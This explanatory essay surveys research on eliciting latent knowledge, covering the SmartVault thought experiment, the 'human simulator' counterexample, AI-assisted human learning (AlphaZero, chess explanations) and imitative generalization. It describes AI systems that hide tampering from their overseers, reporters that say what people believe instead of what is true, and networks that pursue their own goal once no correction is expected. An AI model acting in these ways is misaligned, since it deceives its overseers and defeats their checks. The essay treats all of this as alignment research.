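# Imitative generalization and AI-assisted human understanding as ways to elicit latent knowledge

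## Why better-informed people might get honest answers from a model

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report honestly what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is what the model represents about the world but does not state in its output. For example, a model that predicts video may have to keep track of events off camera, even though it outputs only video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

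People train a model to answer questions by grading its answers, but they can only grade what they understand. Some researchers respond by looking inside the model. Other proposals would try to use AI to raise human understanding to the model's level, so that people could grade the hard answers too. AI systems might help people do science faster, or researchers might search directly for the background knowledge that would let people predict as well as the model does, which is the idea behind imitative generalization.

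### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to work the actuators, so they build an AI to do it. The AI's main part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose video would get a high rating.

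People can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. One of those might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The forecast video would look perfect, and nothing in the search rules out such a plan.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, but they do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might get around any number of cameras, and people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather ask the model. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, something in its computation must reflect the tampering. So they add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. The question "Is the diamond still on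 the pedestal?" has a clear answer, and people could reject a plan after a "no" without knowing how the theft worked.

ARC deliberately defines the problem narrowly, counting a failure only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "knows". Their informal test is roughly whether some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and whether the model performs better because of it. The reporter also doesn't have to teach people new concepts. If people blamed flu on bad air and the AI had a theory of viruses, an honest reporter would not have to explain viruses to them.

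Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does, including any clumsy tampering, and answer questions about what happened. The reporter is trained on those answers, in the hope that it will stay truthful in cases people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already contains a model of the situation, and translating that into human language may be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn.

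### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the plan could fail, they treat both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that one variable depends on another, and probabilities specify how. The person's net might contain a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might contain one for what occupies each point in space. Neither people nor neural networks literally work like this, but the simplification lets us define "figuring out what happened" as fixing the variables we have observed and computing probabilities for the rest.

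Suppose a guard thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with the camera tonight. This is the guard's *prior*, the probability before looking at the evidence. Then the picture flickers. Say that a doctored camera flickers on half of all nights and a normal one on 1% of them. These figures are the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for tampering and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for no tampering. Tampering's share of the total is about 34%, which is the *posterior*, the probability after seeing the evidence. If the thief is good enough to make the picture look exactly as it would on any other night, the likelihoods are equal and the posterior stays at 1%, however closely the guard watches the screen.

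The *direct translator* is a reporter that translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every (x, y, z) position, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* runs only the video and the actions through a copy of the human net and gives the answer a person would reach after watching. After the perfect theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there, because the guard believes it is.

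On the easy training cases, what people believe is also what happened, so both reporters give the same answers. They therefore get the same loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, so the loss doesn't determine which reporter training will produce. Labelling mistakes favour the reporter that says what people believe. Scott Alexander, in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), imagines teaching a language model to stop repeating superstitions about broken mirrors by giving it a list of answers marked right or wrong. If one mark is mistaken, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

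Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They think error rates as low as one in a billion are attainable if people can decline to label anything they are unsure about. That is a strong assumption, but the argument for the human simulator does not depend on the errors, so it makes sense to look first at the case without them.

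ARC also works through a precisely defined toy world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In this version, people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing totals with a short list of objects, such as one that always has five cells and moves diagonally. The predictor models the individual cells. It starts from a prior over whole histories of the grid, discards every history that conflicts with the counts so far, and rescales the remainder into a posterior. The direct translator calculates the probability that an object is at a certain place by adding up the probabilities of all histories with the matching pattern of cells there. The human simulator reduces each history to its counts and repeats the inferences people would make from them.

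Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They treat whoever marks the answers as an evaluator who rewards answers that match their own best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then every model that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. The second result covers training methods that do not favour one equally capable model over another, which excludes methods that favour honest models because of their internal structure. It does not estimate how often the methods it covers would produce a simulator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables, so they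 leave out ontology mismatch, where the model's terms do not match human concepts.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to present-day language models, using it to frame a training method. It cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple measurements of their internal activity recover information about what is true. So the models do seem to have latent knowledge, though whether training on human labels would elicit it is a separate question.

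### Builders, breakers and costs

Nobody knows how likely the human simulator is in practice, and ARC's method does not require knowing. The method resembles a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it would fail, including how the predictor works inside, how people answer questions, and which bad reporter would score as well as the intended one. The builder can press for details and try to show that the story contradicts itself. If the story holds up, the builder has to propose a different strategy.

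In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano gives an example of a failure story that turned out to be impossible, because it needed a computer to run a detailed simulation of a world that contained that same computer. But a less extreme version of the story led to the same failure.

The breaker only has to claim that a predictor could reason with a Bayes net, at least about parts of the world. A strategy meant to work whatever training produces must then handle that case. Christiano and colleagues insist on this worst-case standard because a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after AI becomes superhuman in important areas, perhaps with little warning. Working out a counterexample on paper is also much faster than running an experiment.

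A natural objection is that real neural networks do not run tidy physics simulations or deduce things from axioms, so failures in these simple cases may teach us little. Christiano replies that capable models will probably take some steps of this kind, and that he has seen no alignment method that works *because* a model's thinking is messy. This seems a fair defence of using simple cases as tests, but it means that a counterexample shows only that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, which is weaker than showing that it would fail on a particular model.

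In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, so he does not treat the worst case as a forecast either. To prepare for such a breakdown, ARC is now betting on mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of how a network computes its behaviour that are good enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. Its main effort has therefore shifted from the people who label a model's answers to the model's internals.

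A strategy can also lose the game by being too expensive. ARC compares every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would get by training for performance alone. *Competitiveness* requires the honest version to take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do its original job about as well. Without this requirement the problem would be far easier, since people with enough time and AI help might eventually learn whatever the predictor knows and label every case themselves. But if the honest version were much more expensive, someone would have a strong incentive to deploy the cheaper system. Christiano doesn't set a limit on the acceptable extra expense. He notes in *My research methodology* that it makes a great difference whether a safe method is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive, and that is something to measure.

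### Letting the operator do the labelling

The simplest way to get better labels is to take them from someone who knows more than the audience. In the builder's next proposal, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the audience, and then labels what really happened.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the picture is genuine. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives a wrong answer and is penalised in training. The direct translator answers correctly, provided that the predictor has detected the trick, so for the first time training on the labels favours honest reporting.

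The breaker replies by improving the simulator. The operator found flaw number 9 by thinking in human terms, and could have explained it to the observer in a few minutes. The improved reporter still does its inference within the human net, but much more thoroughly, checking all hundred flaws where a person would check three. Its inference cannot be perfect, because some puzzles are out of reach for anyone (an operator could encrypt a message that no observer would decode), but it can be as good as its computing power allows. If the predictor predicted that the doctored picture would look normal, it must have detected the flaw, and a thorough search through human ideas would presumably find it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator gets the answer wrong as well. Either way, no training case separates the two reporters.

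The direct translator and the improved simulator give different answers later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that uses something missing from the human net. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, for reasons of physics that no human understands. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the improved simulator would not, because even careful reasoning within human concepts would not reveal it. A human operator could have found the same attack only by luck, and would have been surprised by the result.

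The operator's advantage was attention, which a reporter can make up for with computation. But computation alone can't give the reporter an idea that people do not have. For labels to separate honest reporters from simulators, people have to learn things missing from their current picture of the world, so the human net itself has to change. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new strategies, ARC suspected that even this would not be enough, because no improvement in the data would be, and that training would also have to take account of the model's internal structure. However, it considered AI help for the human one of the likelier ways for that suspicion to prove wrong.

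People learning from AI need a way to use its help without simply trusting it, and most of the proposals borrow one of two methods. *Amplification* extends a person's judgment by splitting a question into smaller ones that AI assistants answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses it to build a training signal for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of choosing where to go on holiday, which can be split into questions about climate, flight prices and the state of one's passport. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the second method, *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano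 and colleagues, describes an extra rule called *cross-examination*, which lets one side question separate copies of the other. The copies cannot coordinate their answers, so inconsistencies come to light.

Each of these methods still involves a person. The vault's operator had to judge what happened to a diamond. A person who can revise their picture of the world must instead judge how plausible a new claim was before the data came in, whether the argument for it is sound, and whether "diamond" still means a diamond after they adopt the new ideas. This leaves open whether improving the human removes the reliance on human judgment or only shifts it to different judgments.

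## Using AI to teach people what the model has learned

The builder next proposes using AI systems to help people learn about the world. A person learns by reading, studying or listening to an argument, and humanity as a whole learns by making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science", even everyday learning such as reading. If AI systems learn very quickly, science at its usual pace may not keep up, so people would use other AI systems to do more science and do it faster.

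### What the assistants do

An AI assistant could help with the attack that corrupts a computer's memory through an effect no human understands. The assistant might notice that memory chips sometimes change their contents under harmless-looking conditions, propose an explanation, test it with an experiment, and teach the result to the vault's operator. The operator's net would then have a new variable. The operator could trigger the effect on purpose, take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it, and correctly label the case as tampering.

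This strategy defeats the improved simulator from the previous round. That simulator cannot find an effect missing from the original human net, so it answers that the diamond is safe. Training now penalises it for that answer but does not penalise the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues expect the lessons would probably run alongside the predictor's own training. They add that the same procedure could in practice produce an aligned AI to operate the vault in the person's place.

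The assistants might mislead the people they teach. Researchers hope to prevent this with methods such as debate and *iterated amplification*, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person working with the previous round's assistants. Very roughly, developers would train assistants only on tasks that they can keep splitting until a person can check the smallest pieces directly. Christiano and colleagues warn that there may be no safe way to do this, but for the sake of argument they assume that it works, and that the assistants do science as well as they can and honestly describe what they find.

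That assumption is generous, since getting an AI to give honest descriptions is most of the ELK problem. But it lets the breaker show that the strategy could fail even with honest assistants. Christiano considers difficulties of this kind the most severe for debate and amplification.

### When training is cheaper than explaining

The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. These adjustments need not correspond to any idea a person could follow, whereas science improves our picture of the world through changes that we understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to require the same effort to acquire the same knowledge, and either could require less for any given piece of it. So an assistant that could teach people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation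 to train than the predictor itself.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They compare the cost of training a more powerful AlphaFold with that of training a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explainer would quite plausibly cost much more. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people may know nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

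An honest system has to be competitive, so people can use only a little more computation than the predictor took to train. Suppose the predictor has learned fifty physical effects that could fool the camera, and AI help within that limit can explain only thirty of them. The operator stages thefts with those thirty and labels them correctly. The direct translator and a reporter that simulates the operator after these explanations both get all thirty right, so the labels again don't distinguish them. If the vault's AI later uses a thirty-first effect to hide a theft, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

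In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention that the builder could reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. They accept that a good argument for this would undermine the counterexample, but they do not see how to make one. The breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could discover some fact by some method, and it is hard to catch the breaker in a contradiction.

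The counterexample is about what people can learn with limited resources, so a proof that they could learn everything eventually would not answer it. With unlimited time, people could perhaps study protein folding until they understood every case. The builder would have to prove the much stronger claim that explaining takes only slightly more resources than training. But the breaker has no measurements either. Christiano and colleagues offer AlphaFold as an intuition, so the counterexample describes a possibility, which is all their method requires, and gives little indication of how large the difference in resources would be.

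Evan Murphy (2022), in *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, had expected to find a fundamental flaw in debate or iterated amplification (the "IDA" of the title), but found only that they might need a lot of computation. Murphy suggests giving the reporter enough computation to keep up with the vault's AI. Alternatively, people could use debate to train the vault's AI itself, with AI systems arguing over possible sequences of actions and a human judge choosing among them. Murphy points out that cost hardly matters in the SmartVault story, because the owner of a diamond loses nothing if somebody else protects theirs more cheaply. In an invented yacht-party scene, an owner confesses that the cheap vault has lost the diamond, and friends bring up the debate-based vault that cost five times as much.

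Murphy is right about the diamond, but also accepts that competitiveness could matter a great deal when AI companies are racing each other, and neither suggestion solves the problem there. Nobody knows how much computation would be "enough", and it might be five times what the predictor took or five million times. Choosing plans by debate means giving up any plan that the judge cannot assess even with help. If those are the best plans, the vault works less well and is uncompetitive for that reason. Murphy also became more hopeful about debate after finding no other counterexample to it in ARC's report. This seems a weak reason for hope, because the report set the other difficulties aside by assumption.

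A better response to the counterexample may be to teach people what the predictor has already learned. The counterexample compares two ways of acquiring knowledge from scratch, but a trained predictor already contains the knowledge, and extracting it might take much less effort than discovering it again. The best evidence on this comes from games, where programs play better than any human and researchers can measure whether a person's play has improved.

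### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human chess knowledge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside it for ideas that human players do not have, and then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

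They treated a concept as a vector in the space of the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a position. To find such vectors they used AlphaZero's planning. Before it moves, the program explores a tree of possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same depth in an inferior line. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

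v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

Whatever v measures is then at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the inferior one. Many vectors meet this condition, so the researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They searched positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, hoping to find ideas that the program had learned late in its training.

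Many of the vectors they found represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared its results with those of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than patterns from human games did. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

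The 97.6% of vectors that were discarded include familiar ideas and noise, so that figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student networks played a concept's positions at a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training to reach. Learning a concept from examples was much faster than discovering it, at least once the researchers had found the concept. However, the students were earlier versions of the same network, so they already had most of the machinery that the teacher used.

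For the grandmasters, the researchers turned each concept into puzzles. Each player first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The researchers gave the players no names or descriptions for the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

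| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson (25%) and 24 of 51 after it (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The study taught only four players and had no untaught group to show how much they would have improved anyway. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think world champions already do that. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The study makes it likely that examples alone can teach the best human experts some of what a superhuman network has learned, but it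 doesn't show how much.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, to tempt Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then brought it back to e3. The pawn move weakened the defence around Black's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. A strong player can follow every step once they see it. The individual ideas were known, but combining them in such a position was new.

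The players had to trust that AlphaZero's moves were best. They had good reason to, because the program plays far better than they do and they could explore the consequences on a board. Choosing good moves is enough for a grandmaster, but the vault's operator has to say whether someone has tampered with the camera. People can get better at matching a program's choices without being able to say what guides those choices, and the researchers were not sure exactly what the puzzles for a given concept had in common.

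The ideas may be hard to describe because the network does not organise chess as people do. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. People might still learn what the deeper layers compute, though perhaps not in familiar terms.

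### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, which tested whether ordinary people could learn a machine's strategy and preserve it after the machine was gone. The researchers paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks of nodes. Each player made ten moves, and each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the 400-point links. The researchers expected people to miss it because people tend to avoid losses, but a simple learning program could find it within minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

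The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried the same network themselves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

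Only one person out of 600 in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation used the strategy, although the machines had played only in the first. In the other six, people learned it and then lost it. Every network was new, so players had to learn a general rule rather than memorise a route. In each generation of the mixed populations, about 30–50% of the people described the strategy in words when the researchers asked how they had played.

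This is stronger evidence of teaching than the grandmaster study, because it includes comparison populations and many more people. But the lesson was much easier, because "accept a loss now for a bigger gain later" uses only ideas that everyone already has, while the transistor effect in the SmartVault example would require a new one. The lesson is more like the SmartVault camera flaw that the observer could have found but did not think to check, which is the kind of problem a thorough simulator can handle.

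The learners could also see the scores, which gave them very good evidence about whom to believe. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the machines' lasting influence disappeared when learners copied a random player instead of a successful one. People could also try the strategy and watch their own points go up, so they had to take very little on trust. In the vault, the diamond's absence does not show up in any score that people can see, which is why they wanted to ask the model.

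Brinkmann and colleagues also use AlphaFold as an example. They describe its knowledge as a discovery that people have so far been unable to learn, because its success at predicting protein shapes has not given scientists new intuitions, whereas the strategies of game-playing programs have given people new ideas. This fits the worry that explaining what a model knows could take too much effort, but it may also be that nobody has yet found a good way to extract the explanation.

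### Lessons in conversation

The grandmasters and the network players learned from demonstrations, but a language model could also answer their questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that large language models (LLMs) should actively teach people how the models work. In *agentic interpretability*, a model talks with a user over many turns, tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. It may offer explanations unprompted.

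In one of their examples, Kim and colleagues extend the AlphaZero study by imagining a language model with AlphaZero's ability that tutors a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. The model coins a name for a superhuman concept, sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and adjusts the next lesson to the player's answers. This might work much better than showing everyone the same lines of play, but they did not test it experimentally.

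Kim and colleagues suggest testing the learner after the lessons by asking them to predict whether the model would apply the concept to each of several new examples, then comparing those predictions with the model's actual classifications. This partly suits ELK, which also aims to find out what the model represents. But scoring the test requires access to the model's classifications. In the vault example, researchers would already have to know whether the predictor represents the picture as genuine, so they would have no need to teach anyone. Where researchers lack this access, Kim and colleagues would measure success at a task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves, but this does not help detect a theft that nobody can see.

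The learner in such a conversation has to trust the teacher. Kim and colleagues say their approach relies on a cooperative model and might miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly where safety is at stake. A cooperative model may also be mistaken about itself, just as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues propose that researchers alter parts of the network during the conversation and check whether the model's account fits what happens.

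Another difficulty, specific to ELK, is that a tutor that tracks what its pupil believes has exactly the information a human simulator needs. If developers reward the tutor when the pupil *feels* that an explanation makes sense, they reward it for telling people what they find believable. Testing pupils on new cases would help, but only if someone knows the right answers.

Evidence suggests that a plausible explanation can be a poor guide to new cases. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain why a chess engine preferred one move to another. They showed each model four positions that could arise after the better move and four that could arise after a weaker one, and asked for features that separated the two groups. They then tested the features on 24 new positions. In eight of these, the better move had been followed by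 a mistake that lost the advantage, so a feature that only described how the board looked would probably fail on them.

The explanations did badly, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring 3.1% and the best of the eight models scoring 17.3%. One of Fable 5's features was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. This was true in all the examples the model had seen, but also in every position where the advantage had disappeared. Press and Golubev then had the models propose general chess ideas, kept those that were more common in winning than in losing positions in a set of 200,000, and picked the ones that best fitted each move. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of any model.

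Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 responses (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%), so the true rate could be close to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time. Nobody tested whether reading the explanations improved the players' chess. But if titled players are this unsure which of two chess explanations is better, there is little reason to expect a vault operator to do well on physics that no human has studied.

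A high score would also not be enough for ELK, because Press and Golubev measure whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine used that idea. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, came closer to building a reporter. Their system, QUEEN, connects a language model to the internal activations of a strong chess network. They first trained the connection on questions whose answers a program had verified, such as which pieces can give check. They then trained the system to explain its moves, improving the explanations by searching ahead through the positions those moves led to. QUEEN's estimated rating reached 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on the online chess site Lichess.

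Bhaskar and colleagues judged the accuracy of QUEEN's recommendations by its playing strength, used puzzles to test whether it could support them with correct lines of play, and had language models grade the coherence of its prose. A good move with a false reason could do well on the first two measures, and on the third if the reason sounded sensible. A pupil can test the move by playing it but has to take the reason on trust. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models for Go gave appropriate moves but explained them inaccurately and misused terms.

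## How imitative generalization works

Imitative generalization tests explanations by having people use them, because a language model can give a false reason for a good answer and people may never notice. The method searches for a body of background knowledge, called Z, and scores each candidate on how plausible people find it and how well they predict known data when they use it. An explanation that sounds sensible but leads people to wrong predictions gets a low score. People then use the best Z to answer questions they could not answer before, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

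Christiano first called the idea "learning the prior". Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast that they had tried a lot of names and that none were good.

### A prior that nobody holds

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts with D, a set of pairs (x, y) where x is a question and y is its known answer, and D*, a set of new questions whose answers nobody knows yet. For example, D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* might contain questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual method trains a neural network on D and then uses it to answer the questions in D*.

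Many networks fit D equally well but disagree about D*. Which one a developer gets depends on how training works. It may be the network with the smallest weights, the one gradient descent reaches most easily, or the one that performs best when training switches off random parts of it. These tendencies act as a prior because they favour some patterns over others before there is any data. But no person holds this prior. For example, an economist who had studied D would not prefer a theory of inflation because a network could express it with small weights.

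Christiano thinks this makes networks need more data than they should and generalise in ways people would reject, and he came to see the bad generalisation as a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which works through the proposal's mathematics, gives two reasons why it is one. The first is that a network may learn what Christiano calls the "instrumental policy", which is much like the human simulator. Given input x, this policy outputs the y for which the loss will be smallest, according to the definition quoted in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. It needs information only about things people can verify, so it may be simpler than an honest policy, and a prior that favours simplicity would then favour it.

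The other reason is that a network might acquire a goal and predict well only while doing so serves that goal. Many simple goals would make good predictions useful during training, and the training data cannot rule them out. Once the network expects no further correction, it may stop predicting well.

Both arguments are about what the prior could favour, without measurements of how often it does. They still explain why Christiano wanted to change the prior instead of keeping the network's prior and trying to contain the results.

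### From a hired forecaster to a search

If D and D* are both small, a person can read all of D, learn from it and predict the answers to D* without machine learning. Human beliefs then determine how the lessons of the past data generalize to the future.

Now suppose D is still small but D* contains a million questions. The forecaster reads D and answers 10,000 questions picked at random from D*, and a network learns to predict what the forecaster would say about the other 990,000. The forecaster has already worked out how the future might differ from the past, so the network does not have to.

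The problem is hard when D is too large to read. D might contain billions of examples, while the forecaster has time to read only a few pages. The forecaster needs a summary of what can be learned from D, but nobody can write one because nobody has read D. Christiano proposes searching for the summary. A candidate summary, Z, might contain a few explicit models for extending trends, some background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. A person can make a forecast by assuming Z is true, and can also read Z and judge how likely it is to be true.

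Barnes gave an example on AXRP of knowledge that needs this treatment. Two debaters disagree about whether it is better to think about a physics problem in terms of energy or forces. Neither has a logical argument, because each is relying on what worked in many earlier problems. In an ordinary debate, they could settle this only by going back over those problems, and they would have to do so again for each similar disagreement. Imitative generalization makes one pass over the data and produces a Z that both debaters can consult. This Z might list the kinds of problems where energy arguments have tended to give the right answer.

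### The objective

Christiano chooses Z to make the following sum as large as possible:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

- Prior(Z) is the probability that a person gives to Z being true before seeing the data.
- f(y | x, Z) is the output of a model f that imitates people. It estimates the probability that a person would give to answer y on question x if that person took Z to be true.
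- log is the natural logarithm, so the units are called *nats*. A lead of one nat means that a candidate is about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.
- Z* is the candidate with the highest total.

The sum is Bayes' rule in logarithms, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows. The rule gives the probability of Z after seeing the data as

P(Z | D) = P(D | Z) × P(Z) / P(D).

P(D) is the same for every candidate Z, so it doesn't affect which one is best. If the examples are independent given Z, P(D | Z) is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum. The guard in the SmartVault story did the same calculation with two hypotheses and one flickering picture. Here there may be billions of observations and an enormous number of possible Zs.

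Splitting the calculation this way gives people tasks they can do. A person looks at one example at a time and judges what Z implies about it, and the computer adds up the results. People could not directly report their final opinion of Z given all of D, because they would have to read all of D first.

In a comment on *Learning the prior*, Charlie Steiner asked what would keep f, a neural network, from becoming a general model of the training data and making Z look better than it is. Christiano replied that developers train f to predict what a person would say given Z, not the true answers, and penalise it when it differs from the person, even if the person is wrong. If f has learned the right answer but Z does not help people reach it, using that answer makes its predictions of what people would say less accurate. A fact about the data therefore improves the score only if it is in Z, where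 people can use it.

Steiner also suggested that Z might contain odd patterns from which f would learn things that no person could read there. Christiano answered that Z's only purpose is to help a person make predictions. As long as f imitates people accurately, training rewards Z only for providing that help. But if f made systematic mistakes about how people would read unusual text, a strong search might find a Z that exploited them, so f has to stay accurate on the candidates that the search is currently trying.

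### Barnes's procedure

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, turns the objective into a training procedure, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer.

1. People judge how plausible various Zs are, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
2. People look at a question and answer from D, suppose that a certain Z is true, and judge how plausible the answer is. A second model learns to predict these judgments.
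3. A search looks for the Z with the highest total, using the two models in place of people.
4. As the search moves to new Zs, people judge some of those as well, and developers retrain both models on the fresh judgments.
5. When the search has found Z*, people use it to answer a sample of the new questions in D*.
6. A third model learns to imitate these informed answers, and then answers the rest of D*.

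Without the models in the first two steps, people would have to make a billion judgments to compare just 1,000 candidates on a million examples. Barnes doesn't expect people to state useful probabilities for a whole body of knowledge, so they would instead say which of two candidates is more plausible, and developers would fit the model to many such comparisons. The three models could share most of their weights.

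Refreshing the judgments matters because the search favors whatever scores well. Suppose people have judged only textbooks, and the search starts producing something closer to numerology. A model trained on those judgments might give the numerology a good score by accident, and the search would then produce more of it. New human judgments correct the mistake. Christiano notes that f only has to be right about values of Z near the current one, which may not be much harder than learning without Z.

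People still judge how likely a claim is on its face and what it implies about a particular case. In the vault example, D could pair past footage and actions with what the camera showed next. A good Z might include the strange effect in memory chips, because people who know about it can better predict which footage will follow. People would also use Z to judge whether the diamond is still there, and a reporter would learn from their answers. Claims about what the camera will show can be tested against the labels on the footage, but the answer about the diamond depends on people drawing the right conclusion from Z.

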